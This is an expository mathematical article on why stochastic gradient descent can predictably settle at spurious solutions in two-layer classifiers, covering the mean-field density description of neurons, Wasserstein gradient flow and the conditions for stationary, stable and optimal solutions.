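# Predictable failure of stochastic gradient descent in simple two-layer classifiers

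## Two-layer classifiers, SGD and what counts as failure

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network. It starts from random weights and adjusts them a little after each example, in the direction that lowers the error on that example. It isn't guaranteed to find the best weights. On some tasks it ends at weights that classify no better than chance, or that get whole groups of inputs wrong, even though other weights of the same network would solve the task. People usually discover such a failure only by training the network, but for a few simple two-layer networks, mathematicians can predict it. The phrase "predictable failure" comes from *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018), which constructs an example where SGD fails from small starting weights and succeeds from larger ones.

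### The network and its loss

A classifier receives an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and has to put it in one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. A two-layer network does this with $N$ hidden units, or neurons; $N$ is its width. Neuron $i$ has a vector $w_i$ of $d$ weights, an offset $b_i$ and an output weight $a_i$, and the network computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i).$$

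Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, adds its offset and passes the result through a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation. The network multiplies each neuron's output by its $a_i$ and averages the results to get $f(x)$, whose sign is the predicted class. Many papers omit the factor $1/N$, which changes the size of the output but not its sign. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$. A ReLU neuron's output is zero on one side of a plane in input space and rises linearly on the other.

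The hidden neurons are useful because their activation is nonlinear. In the exclusive-or (XOR) task, for example, each of two coordinates is $+1$ or $-1$, and the class is $+1$ if they agree and $-1$ if they differ. No linear function $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ can separate the classes. Its values at the two agreeing points add up to $2b$, as do its values at the two differing points, but separating the classes would require the first sum to be positive and the second negative. Four ReLU neurons are enough. Two of them add up to $|x_1+x_2|$ and the other two to $|x_1-x_2|$, and the first sum minus the second is $2$ when the coordinates agree and $-2$ when they differ.

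Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The square loss is $\ell=(y-f(x))^2$, the squared distance between label and output. Cross-entropy treats the output as a probability instead. With labels $0$ and $1$, the network assigns probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ to class $1$, and the loss is

$$\ell=-y f(x)+\log\bigl(1+e^{f(x)}\bigr),$$

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Mei and colleagues work with the square loss and sketch, without a rigorous proof, how their equations carry over to others. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, use cross-entropy, plus a small penalty on large weights.

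Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the data distribution,

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y,f(x;\theta)),$$

so it measures generalisation, that is, performance on inputs the network has not met. A useful reference value: with labels $\pm1$ and the square loss, a network that outputs zero for everything has population risk exactly 1. The misclassification rate, the probability that the sign of $f(x)$ is wrong, is a separate number. The two usually fall together, but not always.

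### Training on a stream of examples

Training starts from random weights. Typically, each coordinate of $w_i$ is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance $\kappa^2/d$, so $w_i$ has length close to $\kappa$ when $d$ is large. Randomness is necessary because neurons with equal weights receive equal corrections and so remain identical, as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*.

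At step $k$ SGD takes one example $(x_k,y_k)$ and moves the weights against the gradient of its loss:

$$\theta^{k+1}=\theta^k-s_k\nabla_\theta\,\ell\bigl(y_k,f(x_k;\theta^k)\bigr).$$

The number $s_k$ is the step size. For the square loss, and with the factor $1/N$ absorbed into the step size, the correction to the weights of one neuron is

$$w_i^{k+1}=w_i^k+2s_k\,\bigl(y_k-f(x_k)\bigr)\,a_i\,\sigma'(\langle w_i^k,x_k\rangle+b_i)\,x_k.$$

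The neuron moves along the input $x_k$ by an amount proportional to the network's current error and to the slope $\sigma'$ of the activation at that input. If the slope is zero, the neuron does not move, however large the error. If the slope is negative, the correction reverses direction. The shape of $\sigma$ therefore affects training as well as what the network can represent.

In *one-pass* SGD, every step uses a new example. Mei and colleagues assume this throughout and argue that it is close to practice in large applications, where data are so plentiful that each example is used a few times at most. Under this assumption, the current weights do not depend on the next example, so the step averaged over that example is exactly a step down the gradient of the population risk $R$. Individual steps scatter around this average, but the scatter largely cancels when the steps are small.

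### Two valleys

A network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show how descent can go wrong. Suppose its population risk were

$$L(w)=3w^4-4w^3-12w^2+32.$$

The slope is $12w(w+1)(w-2)$, which vanishes at $w=-1$, $w=0$ and $w=2$, where the risk is 27, 32 and 0. The curve has a shallow valley on the left, a deep one on the right and a low hill between them. The point $w=-1$ is a *local minimum* because every small move away from it raises the risk, even though the risk is much lower at $w=2$. Descent by small steps ends at $-1$ if it starts at any negative $w$, and at $2$ if it starts at any positive $w$. These two sets of starting points are the *basins of attraction* of the two valleys.

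At the top of the hill the slope is also zero, but the slightest push sends the weight down one side or the other. If we add a second weight $v$ and let the risk be $L(w)+v^2$, the point $w=v=0$ is a minimum in the direction of $v$ and a maximum in the direction of $w$, which makes it a *saddle*. Descent can get very close to a saddle and stay near it for a long time.

With such a curve, we can predict how often training will fail without running it. If the starting weight is normally distributed with mean 0.5, the chance of ending in the bad valley equals the chance that this weight is negative. That is about 2% for a standard deviation of 0.25 and about 31% for a standard deviation of 1.

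### What counts as failure

Let $R_*$ be the lowest population risk that a network of the given width can reach. SGD counts as failing when the network can represent a good classifier, so $R_*$ is low, but training settles at a risk above $R_*$ and neither more data nor smaller steps will close the gap. The point where training settles is then a *spurious solution*. In the one-weight example, it is $w=-1$, with a gap of 27.

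Converging to a spurious solution is different from overfitting. An overfitted network has a low loss on its training examples and a high loss on new ones, and the usual remedy is more data. At a spurious solution, the loss is high on both, and training on more data leaves the network at the same solution.

Lack of capacity is a different problem. When a linear classifier is trained on XOR, for example, $R_*$ itself is high, and the remedy is to add neurons. Extra neurons can also make spurious solutions rarer, but they do not always eliminate them. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a bad local minimum for plain ReLU networks that persists at arbitrarily large width.

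Divergence is easier to recognise because the weight never settles. On the curve above, a run that starts at $w=3$ with a step size of 0.1, which is too large, moves to $-11.4$ on the first step and to about 1,895 on the second. A smaller step size prevents this, but in the shallow valley it only makes the descent to $w=-1$ smoother.

A plateau, a long stretch during which the risk barely moves before it drops, is hard to distinguish from failure. In the one-weight example, a start at $w=0.001$ is just on the good side of the hill. The weight at first grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so the escape time increases with the logarithm of $1/w$, and a start at one millionth takes roughly twice as long as a start at one thousandth. The risk stays near 32, higher than at the spurious solution, until the weight escapes, and then it falls to zero. In experiments by Mei and colleagues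 with $N=800$ ReLU neurons and $d=320$ input coordinates, the risk also went through long flat stretches and still ended very low. A flat risk curve is thus weak evidence of failure. To tell a plateau from failure, one has to analyse the dynamics and determine whether the weights are near a point that attracts nearby weights or one that training will eventually leave.

With one-pass SGD, a spurious solution is a failure of both optimisation and generalisation. Error on new data is usually split into the error on the training set, which optimisation should reduce, and the gap between that and the error on fresh examples. One-pass training has no fixed training set to memorise, and SGD descends the population risk itself. If it stops at too high a risk, the network classifies new inputs badly solely because optimisation failed. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang,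 Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) show for one family of ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs that local minima of the population risk correspond to attracting fixed points of one-pass SGD.

### From XOR to prediction

People ran into the problem as soon as they could train hidden neurons. XOR was the classic test, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had made the limits of networks without hidden neurons famous in 1969. Rumelhart and colleagues, who presented back-propagation (an efficient way to compute the gradient through several layers), trained small networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck only twice. Both times the network had two hidden neurons and no direct connections from input to output. It answered two of the four patterns correctly and gave 0.5, midway between the two possible answers, on the others. Further training made the weights larger without improving the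 answers. They called this a local minimum and judged such minima to be rare. But the system escaped when they doubled the step size, and Hamey, in *XOR has no local minima*, later proved that the XOR error surface has none. The two runs were more likely on a very flat part of the surface than in a local minimum, and even careful experimenters can easily mistake one for the other.

A perceptron is a single threshold unit whose learning rule always finds a separating plane if one exists. Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, constructed sets of points that a plane can separate but that back-propagation fails to separate, and showed that networks with hidden layers can fail in this way too. Two of their examples, both for networks without a hidden layer, show different reasons for the failure. In one, the error has a unique minimum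 that misclassifies some of the points, so the loss causes the failure even though descent finds the minimum. In the other, four points in the plane are enough to produce local minima with a large basin of attraction, which is much closer to a spurious solution as defined above.

Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, added an example with binary inputs, 125 training instances, a sigmoid output and no hidden layer, in which the error function has a local minimum that is not global. They explained that the error is a sum of terms, one per instance, which are minimised by different weights. Because the sigmoid makes these terms non-convex, their sum can have more than one local minimum. They also showed that, for separable data, these bad minima disappear if the loss doesn't penalise outputs that overshoot the target on the correct side. Gradient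 descent then reaches a separating solution from any start in finitely many steps. The loss function is therefore part of the task specification, and a prediction of failure under one loss may not hold under another.

Nobody could yet predict which starts would fail. Around 1990, in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack trained two-neuron XOR networks from weights drawn uniformly between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. Failures within 50,000 passes through the patterns were uncommon for $\rho$ up to 0.5, but rose from 5 to 50 per cent as $\rho$ went from 2 to 4. They also mapped two-dimensional slices of the space of starting weights, using 40,000 training runs for each picture, and found fractal-like borders between starts that led to different outcomes. Their step sizes for the XOR pictures were large, between 2.75 and 3.5, and they named the non-zero step size as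 one of the causes. The maps record outcomes but do not explain them, and they cover only the slices that Kolen and Pollack chose to run.

Calling a failure *predictable* is a stronger claim. It means that, for a given loss and step size, the outcome follows from the data distribution, the activation, the width and the distribution of the initial weights, before anyone trains the network. The forecast can be a definite result, as in the designed case of Mei and colleagues, where the scale of the initial weights determines which of two final risks SGD reaches. It can also be a probability, as in the XOR task with Gaussian clusters that Ben Arous and colleagues analyse, where the random draw of the initial weights determines the outcome. Both kinds of forecast use the same method as the curve with two valleys: find the resting points, see which of them attract, and work out which basin contains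 the starting point. The method is harder to apply to a network because of its size. The designed case has 800 neurons with 320 weights each, so the curve becomes a surface over 256,000 dimensions, and no one can list its valleys by inspection.

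## Describing many neurons by one density

If two neurons in a network trade places, each keeping its weights, the network computes the same function and has the same risk. The risk therefore depends only on what share of the neurons has weights of each kind, which can be described by a density over the possible weights of one neuron. Mei and colleagues derive an equation for how SGD moves this density. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, and Chizat and Bach obtained closely related results soon after the first version of that paper. The density has as many dimensions as one neuron has weights, regardless of the number of neurons, and in a symmetric task most of these dimensions can be removed.

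### Single neurons and pairs of neurons

From here on, $\theta_i=(a_i,b_i,w_i)$ stands for the weights of neuron $i$ alone, and $\sigma_*(x;\theta_i)=a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i)$ for its output. The network's output $f(x)$ is the average of these outputs. The square loss expands into $y^2-2yf(x)+f(x)^2$, where $f$ is a sum over neurons and $f^2$ a sum over pairs of neurons. Taking expectations over a fresh example gives

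$$R_N(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)=R_\#+\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N V(\theta_i)+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^N U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

with

$$R_\#=\mathbb{E}\,y^2,\qquad V(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\,[y\,\sigma_*(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}\,[\sigma_*(x;\theta)\,\sigma_*(x;\theta')].$$

The constant $R_\#$ is the risk of a network that always outputs zero, which is 1 for labels $\pm1$. The term $V$ depends on one neuron and the labels, and is negative when the neuron's output tends to have the same sign as the label. Descent on $V$ alone would move every neuron towards the weights whose output agrees best with the labels. The term $U$ depends on two neurons. It is large when they give similar outputs on the same inputs, so it penalizes redundancy, and it is negative when their outputs tend to cancel.

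Suppose, for example, that every neuron outputs exactly $m$ times the label. Then $V=-m$ and $U=m^2$, and the risk is $1-2m+m^2=(1-m)^2$, which is lowest at $m=1$. The risk rises when $m$ exceeds 1 because of the pair term $m^2$, without which it would keep falling as $m$ increased.

Now replace the list of neurons by a density $\rho$ over the weights of one neuron. The sums become integrals:

$$R(\rho)=R_\#+2\int V(\theta)\,\rho(d\theta)+\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta)\,\rho(d\theta').$$

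A network with $N$ neurons corresponds to a density made of $N$ spikes, each of mass $1/N$, and for such a density $R(\rho)$ equals $R_N$. Smooth densities describe networks with infinitely many neurons, and a finite network can come close to any of them. Drawing $N$ neurons at random from the best density gives an expected risk at most $K/N$ above the minimum of $R(\rho)$, where $K$ is the mean squared output of a single neuron. The lowest risk at width $N$ is therefore within $K/N$ of that minimum.

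### How SGD moves the density

Define the potential

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta').$$

If $f(x;\rho)$ denotes the output of the network with density $\rho$, substituting the definitions of $V$ and $U$ turns this into

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[(y-f(x;\rho))\,\sigma_*(x;\theta)\bigr].$$

So $\Psi$ is low at weights where a neuron's output matches the network's remaining error. Averaged over a fresh example, the SGD correction to neuron $i$ is $-2s_k\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\rho)$, which points straight downhill on the surface $\Psi$. All neurons share this surface, but it changes shape as they move because the network's error changes.

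To pass to continuous time, let the step size be $s_k=\varepsilon\,\xi(k\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $\xi$ a fixed schedule, and measure time as $t=k\varepsilon$. A neuron at $\theta$ then has velocity $-2\xi(t)\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)$, and the density obeys

$$\partial_t\rho_t=2\xi(t)\,\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr).$$

Mei and colleagues call this equation the *distributional dynamics*. The divergence, written $\nabla\cdot$, measures the net flow out of a small region, so under this equation the mass in a region grows by what flows in and shrinks by what flows out. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, explains that one can describe the same motion either by following each particle or by watching the density at fixed places. Here the particles are neurons, and they move in the space of weights.

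The *mean-field limit* is the limit in which $N$ grows and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. Each neuron contributes only $1/N$ of the network's output, so its influence on any other neuron vanishes and only the density matters. The noise in individual SGD steps averages out because a unit of time contains roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps, each of order $\varepsilon$. Mei and colleagues prove that the distribution of SGD's neurons converges to $\rho_t$ over any fixed time interval, with an explicit error bound.

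In this limit, the description no longer depends on which random examples were drawn or on the network's width. Two wide networks whose starting weights come from the same distribution follow almost the same path, and the wider one stays closer to the limiting path. Adding neurons therefore will not help if that path leads to a bad solution.

The risk cannot rise along the path. It changes at the rate

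$$\frac{d}{dt}R(\rho_t)=-4\xi(t)\int\|\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\|^2\,\rho_t(d\theta),$$

which is negative as long as some of the neurons are on a slope of $\Psi$. The same was true of the one-weight curve with two valleys, though, where the risk fell all the way to the bottom of the wrong valley.

### A convex risk that can still trap training

At first sight, the density seems to remove the wrong valleys. Take two networks and pool their neurons, a share $1-s$ from the first and $s$ from the second. The pooled network outputs the weighted average of the two outputs. Squaring is a convex operation, so its risk is at most the weighted average of the two risks:

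$$R\bigl((1-s)\rho_0+s\rho_1\bigr)\le(1-s)R(\rho_0)+sR(\rho_1).$$

This makes $R(\rho)$ a convex function of $\rho$, although the risk is usually not convex in the weights. If $\rho_1$ is the best density and $\rho_0$ has higher risk, then mixing even a tiny share of $\rho_1$ into $\rho_0$ lowers the risk. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so one might expect descent to find the lowest risk.

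Mixing in a share of $\rho_1$ makes some neurons jump from their old weights to new ones, possibly far away. SGD cannot do this, because it moves a neuron to new weights only through the weights in between. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to the particles of a gas, whose density cannot drop in one place and rise in a distant one unless particles travel between the two. Physicists call this local conservation of mass. In particular, if the density consists of two disjoint pieces throughout some period of training, the share of neurons in each piece stays the same.

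A small invented example shows how this produces a failure. Let the input be a single number equal to the label, $x=y=\pm1$, and let each neuron have one weight $\theta$ and output $g(\theta)x$. The curve $g$ has a peak of height 0 at $\theta=-1$, a dip down to $-1$ at $\theta=0$, and a peak of height 1 at $\theta=1$. If $m$ is the average of $g$ over all neurons, the network outputs $mx$, and

$$R(\rho)=(1-m)^2,\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=-(1-m)\,g(\theta).$$

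Since $m$ is below 1 until every neuron is at the right-hand peak, moving downhill on $\Psi$ means moving uphill on $g$. Neurons that start to the left of the dip climb to $\theta=-1$, where they output zero, and those that start to the right climb to $\theta=1$, where they output the label. If a fraction $p$ of the neurons start on the left, $m$ tends to $1-p$ and the risk tends to $p^2$. If all of them start on the left, the trained network outputs zero for every input and has risk 1, although placing every neuron at $\theta=1$ would give risk 0.

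With half of the neurons on each side, training ends at a risk of 0.25. Moving a tenth of all neurons from the left peak to the right one would reduce the risk to 0.16, as convexity implies. But these neurons would have to cross the dip, where they output the wrong label, and the risk would be 0.36 if they were all at the bottom. Every neuron at the left peak is at a local minimum of $\Psi$, so training does not move any of them.

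Conservation of mass alone does not trap neurons. A piece of the density can drift through weight space as a whole, or spread until it joins another piece, and mass can then pass from one region to the other if $\Psi$ slopes that way. In the example, the two groups stay apart because a permanent ridge of $\Psi$ separates them. In a real network, $\Psi$ changes during training and a ridge may disappear, so predicting failure requires tracking $\Psi$ as well as the density.

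### Descent with a charge for distance

This kind of motion is called a *Wasserstein gradient flow*. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the mass of one distribution must travel to form another. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) starts with the simplest case, two clouds with the same number of points. A pairing matches each point in the first cloud with its own point in the second, and the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that any pairing gives. For the clouds $\{0,1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ on a line, pairing 0 with 1 and 1 with 2 gives an average squared distance of 1. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 1 gives 2. So the distance is $\sqrt{1} = 1$.

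Ordinary gradient descent also has a description in terms of distance. In a short time $\tau$, the weight moves to the place that makes the sum of the loss and a charge for distance, $(\text{distance})^2/2\tau$, as small as possible. A Wasserstein gradient flow does the same with densities. As Mei and colleagues explain, the distributional dynamics carries $\rho_t$, in a short time $\tau$, approximately to the density $\rho$ with the smallest value of

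$$\frac{W_2(\rho_t,\rho)^2}{2\tau\,\xi(t)}+R(\rho).$$

The penalty on movement explains why neurons do not jump. Moving a small share $s$ of the neurons over a distance $\ell$ adds a penalty of $s\ell^2/(2\xi\tau)$, but reduces the risk by at most a fixed multiple of $s$. As $\tau$ shrinks, the penalty for any fixed distance grows without limit, so only very short moves can lower the sum of risk and penalty. A short move of length $\delta$ down the slope of $\Psi$ lowers the risk by about $2s\delta\|\nabla\Psi\|$, and the sum is smallest when $\delta=2\xi\tau\|\nabla\Psi\|$. Dividing this length by $\tau$ gives $2\xi\|\nabla\Psi\|$, the speed of a neuron in the distributional dynamics.

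The risk is convex along paths that mix two densities, but SGD can only move neurons, and the risk need not be convex along the paths they take. In the invented example, the risk is 1 when all neurons are at $\theta=-1$ and 0 when they are all at $\theta=1$. Mixing these two networks in equal parts gives a risk of 0.25. Moving every neuron halfway from $-1$ to $1$ instead puts them all at the bottom of the dip, where the risk is 4. Peyré notes that energies built from pairs of particles, as $R(\rho)$ is, generally lack convexity along such transport paths. Global convergence theorems exist for two-layer networks, but they need further assumptions on the activation and the starting density.

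### Two Gaussian clouds and a single variable

The distributional dynamics is still an equation in many dimensions, but Mei and colleagues reduce it to one dimension for a highly symmetric task. The two classes are equally likely and have the same centre. In class $+1$ each coordinate of the input is an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $1+\Delta$, and in class $-1$ the standard deviation is $1-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ lies between 0 and 1. No plane separates the classes, because they differ only in their spread around the same point. The length of $x$ does separate them when $d$ is large, because it is close to $(1+\Delta)\sqrt d$ in one class and to $(1-\Delta)\sqrt d$ in the other. No single neuron in the network computes this length, so the network has to combine many projections $\langle w_i,x\rangle$ as a substitute.

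The neurons have no offsets and no trainable output weights, so neuron $i$ outputs $\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle)$. The activation $\sigma(t)$ is $-2.5$ for $t\le 0.5$ and $7.5$ for $t\ge 1.5$, and it increases linearly in between.

For a fixed $w$ of length $r$, the projection $\langle w,x\rangle$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $(1\pm\Delta)r$. The direction of $w$ has no effect on it. Let $q(s)=\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(sG)$, with $G$ a standard normal variable, and write $q_\pm(r)=q((1\pm\Delta)r)$ for the neuron's average output in each class. Then

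$$V(w)=v(r)=-\tfrac12\bigl[q_+(r)-q_-(r)\bigr],$$

which is lowest at the length where the neuron's average outputs in the two classes differ most.

The pair term $U(w,w')$ depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, neither the data nor the equation introduces one, so the density stays spherically symmetric throughout training. Averaging $U$ over all angles then leaves a function $u_d(r,r')$ of the two lengths. This reduction works only for the density, because no finite set of neurons is unchanged under every rotation.

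What remains is an equation for $\bar\rho_t$, the distribution of the lengths $r=\|w\|$:

$$\partial_t\bar\rho_t=2\xi(t)\,\partial_r\bigl(\bar\rho_t\,\partial_r\psi(r;\bar\rho_t)\bigr),\qquad \psi(r;\bar\rho)=v(r)+\int u_d(r,r')\,\bar\rho(dr').$$

It becomes simpler still as $d$ grows. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the projections of an input on them are nearly independent within each class, and $u_d(r,r')$ tends to $\frac12[q_+(r)q_+(r')+q_-(r)q_-(r')]$. The limiting risk is

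$$\bar R_\infty(\bar\rho)=\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\int q_+\,d\bar\rho\Bigr)^2+\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\int q_-\,d\bar\rho\Bigr)^2.$$

The network now gives nearly the same output for every input in a class. This output is the average of $q_+$ over the neurons for the positive class and the average of $q_-$ for the negative class. The risk is zero when these averages are $+1$ and $-1$, respectively.

Whether the neurons can achieve this depends on $\Delta$. Mei and colleagues find a threshold at about 0.47 for infinite $d$. Below it, the lowest possible risk is positive, and the best density gives all weight vectors the same length. Above it, zero risk is possible, but usually only with a mixture of lengths. For example, at $\Delta=0.8$, a common length of about 1.4 gives the correct output of $+1$ for the wide class but about $-2.45$ for the narrow one. A common length of about 4.6 gives the correct output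 for the narrow class but about 2 for the wide one. One density that gets both right gives half of the weight vectors a length of about 0.7 and the other half a length of about 9.4.

### The reduced equation against SGD

To check the reduction, Mei and colleagues trained a network with $d=40$, $N=800$ and $\Delta=0.8$ by SGD, with a constant step size of $10^{-6}$. The starting weights had $\kappa=0.8$, so their lengths were close to 0.8, with a spread of about 0.09. They plotted a histogram of the 800 lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million steps. To compute the prediction, they represented $\bar\rho_t$ by 400 lengths drawn from the same starting distribution, moved these according to the equation for infinite $d$, and combined the results of 100 such calculations.

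The predicted and observed histograms match closely at all three times. This is a demanding test because the lengths at $\Delta=0.8$ do not cluster around one value, so the equation must predict the whole shape of the distribution. More data would make the comparison more convincing, since the histograms come from one SGD run and Mei and colleagues compare them with the prediction by eye. The close match is more impressive because the calculation takes $d$ to be infinite, while the run used $d=40$.

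At $\Delta=0.2$ the lengths stay close together throughout, so an even cruder calculation suffices. Mei and colleagues replaced the whole density with a single length, started it at 0.8 and moved it in the direction that reduces the risk. The resulting risk curve agreed well with that of a network with 32,000 weights.

They also tested whether SGD ends at a good solution on this task. For a range of values of $\Delta$ and $d$, they computed the lowest possible risk by minimising $R(\rho)$ over spherically symmetric densities. They compared this with the risk after 10 million steps of SGD, using one run per setting and this time starting from weights with $\kappa=0.4$. SGD came close to the minimum, so with this activation the neurons reach a good arrangement even though they cannot jump.

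## Stationary, stable and optimal are three different things

SGD came close to the lowest possible risk on the two Gaussian clouds, but the distributional dynamics does not guarantee this. The first step in predicting a failure is to find the densities at which the neurons would stop moving.

### Level ground and lowest ground

A neuron with weights $\theta$ moves at velocity $-2\xi\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)$. A density $\rho$ is therefore *stationary* exactly when this gradient vanishes wherever $\rho$ has mass:

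$$\operatorname{supp}\rho\subseteq\{\theta:\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)=0\}.$$

The support of $\rho$, written $\operatorname{supp}\rho$, is the set of weights at which there are neurons. The density is *optimal*, meaning that no other density has a lower risk, exactly when all of its mass lies where $\Psi$ is smallest:

$$\operatorname{supp}\rho\subseteq\arg\min_{\theta}\Psi(\theta;\rho).$$

Mei and colleagues prove both statements. The condition for optimality follows from an exact expansion of the risk. For any other density $\nu$,

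$$R(\nu)-R(\rho)=2\int\Psi(\theta;\rho)\,(\nu-\rho)(d\theta)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x;\nu)-f(x;\rho))^2\bigr].$$

The last term is never negative. If $\rho$ has all its mass at the minimum of $\Psi$, the integral is not negative either, so no $\nu$ does better. If some neurons sit where $\Psi$ is $D$ above its minimum, moving a small share $s$ of the neurons from there to the minimum changes the risk by $-2Ds$ plus a multiple of $s^2$, which lowers the risk when $s is small enough.

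Stationarity thus depends only on the surface near each neuron, while optimality depends on the surface over all of weight space. Spurious solutions are stationary but not optimal. If half of the neurons in the invented two-peak example are at $\theta=-1$ and half are at $\theta=1$, the surface is $\Psi=-g/2$, with height $0$ at the left peak of $g$, $\frac12$ at the dip and $-\frac12$ at the right peak. The surface is level at both groups, so the density is stationary, but the left group is $\frac12$ above the lowest point. Moving some of its neurons to the right peak would therefore lower the risk.

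The optimality condition also explains the threshold of about 0.47 for the two Gaussian clouds. Mei and colleagues found the best common length $r_*$ for each $\Delta$, then checked numerically whether any other length gave a lower $\psi$. When $d$ was large and $\Delta$ was below the threshold, none did, so no mixture of lengths could improve on the common one.

### All neurons at one point

The simplest stationary densities describe networks in which every neuron has the same weights $\theta_*$. Such a density is a single spike, or point mass, written $\delta_{\theta_*}$. Theorem 6 of Mei and colleagues says when it is stationary and gives a condition under which it is stable. The theorem assumes that $V$ and $U$ are twice differentiable, with bounded gradients and bounded, continuous second derivatives. The point mass is stationary if and only if

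$$\nabla V(\theta_*)+\nabla_1U(\theta_*,\theta_*)=0,$$

where $\nabla_1$ is the gradient in the first argument. The surface $\Psi$ depends on where the neurons are, so a solution is a point that is level on the surface produced by having all the neurons there.

Stability depends on the matrix

$$H_0=\nabla^2V(\theta_*)+\nabla^2_{1,1}U(\theta_*,\theta_*).$$

This is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of $\Psi(\theta;\delta_{\theta_*})$ at $\theta_*$. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all positive, the matrix is *positive definite* and $\theta_*$ lies at the bottom of a bowl. The theorem then guarantees a radius $r_0>0$ with the following property. If every neuron lies within $r_0$ of $\theta_*$ at some time $t_0$, all of them converge to $\theta_*$, and their mean squared distance from it shrinks exponentially:

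$$\int\|\theta-\theta_*\|^2\rho_t(d\theta)\le e^{-\lambda(t-t_0)}\quad\text{for some }\lambda>0.$$

On a fixed surface this would be obvious, because each neuron would slide to the bottom of the bowl. But the surface moves with the neurons. If their average position is off by $\mu$, the surface at $\theta_*$ acquires a slope of about $C\mu$, where

$$C=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\sigma_*(x;\theta_*)\,\nabla_\theta\sigma_*(x;\theta_*)^{\mathsf T}\bigr].$$

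This slope pushes every neuron in the direction $-C\mu$. Since $C$ has no negative eigenvalues, the push never drives the average further from $\theta_*$, but it can drive an individual neuron further out if that neuron is on the opposite side of $\theta_*$ from the average. The proof therefore also shows that, as long as the mean squared distance from $\theta_*$ is small, the extra slope is weaker than the bowl's own slope near the rim, so neurons there still move inwards. This keeps the neurons in the bowl, where their mean squared distance continues to shrink, so the estimate continues to hold.

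A stable network can still perform badly. In the example with two peaks, if all neurons are at $\theta=-1$, then $\Psi=-g$ and $H_0=-g''(-1)$, which is positive for a rounded peak. Theorem 6 therefore shows that a network with risk 1 is stable. The theorem cannot establish stability for the perfect network, which has all neurons at $\theta=1$. Since $\Psi$ averages a neuron's output against the remaining error, and this network has none, $\Psi$ is zero everywhere and so is $H_0$. The same holds for any task in which the network reaches zero risk, so $H_0$ can be positive definite only where some error remains.

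### Moving together and moving apart

It may seem odd that $H_0$ decides stability, because it describes the surface with the other neurons held in place. The expansion of the risk shows why. Let the neurons leave $\theta_*$ by small displacements with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $Q$, which measures their spread around that average. To second order,

$$R(\rho)-R(\delta_{\theta_*})\approx\operatorname{tr}(H_0Q)+\mu^{\mathsf T}H_1\mu,\qquad H_1=H_0+C.$$

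If all neurons shift by the same amount, $Q=0$ and only $H_1$ matters. If they spread out around an unchanged average, $\mu=0$ and only $H_0$ matters. If only one of the $N$ neurons moves, by $h$, the formula gives $\frac1N h^{\mathsf T}(H_0+\frac1N C)h$, which depends almost entirely on $H_0$ in a wide network.

The extra term $C$ is the penalty for changing the network's output. Shifting two neurons together changes the output in proportion to the size of the shift. If they move in opposite directions, their effects on the output cancel to first order, so this penalty disappears. Because $C$ has no negative eigenvalues, $H_1$ is positive definite whenever $H_0$ is. The converse can fail, so requiring $H_0$ to be positive definite is the stricter test.

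The two matrices can have opposite signs, as in a task with two equally likely inputs, A with label $-1$ and B with label $+1$. Let a neuron with a single weight $\theta$ output $2\theta-1$ on A and $\theta^2$ on B. With all neurons at $\theta=0$, the network is correct on A, outputs 0 on B and has risk $\frac12$. If all neurons move to $\theta$, the risk rises to $\frac12+\theta^2+\frac12\theta^4$, so the point looks like a local minimum. But if half move to $\theta$ and half to $-\theta$, the output on A stays correct and the risk falls to $\frac12(1-\theta^2)^2$, reaching zero at $\theta=1$. Here $H_1=1$ and $H_0=-1$.

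We can solve this case completely. With $\xi=\frac12$, a neuron at $\theta$ has velocity $-2\mu+(1-s)\theta$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the averages of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$ over all neurons. The average $\mu$ shrinks at rate $1+s$, and each neuron's deviation from it grows at rate $1-s$ while $s<1$. A start with identical weights therefore ends at $\theta=0$ with risk $\frac12$. Any start with some spread can stall near that point but eventually reaches zero risk.

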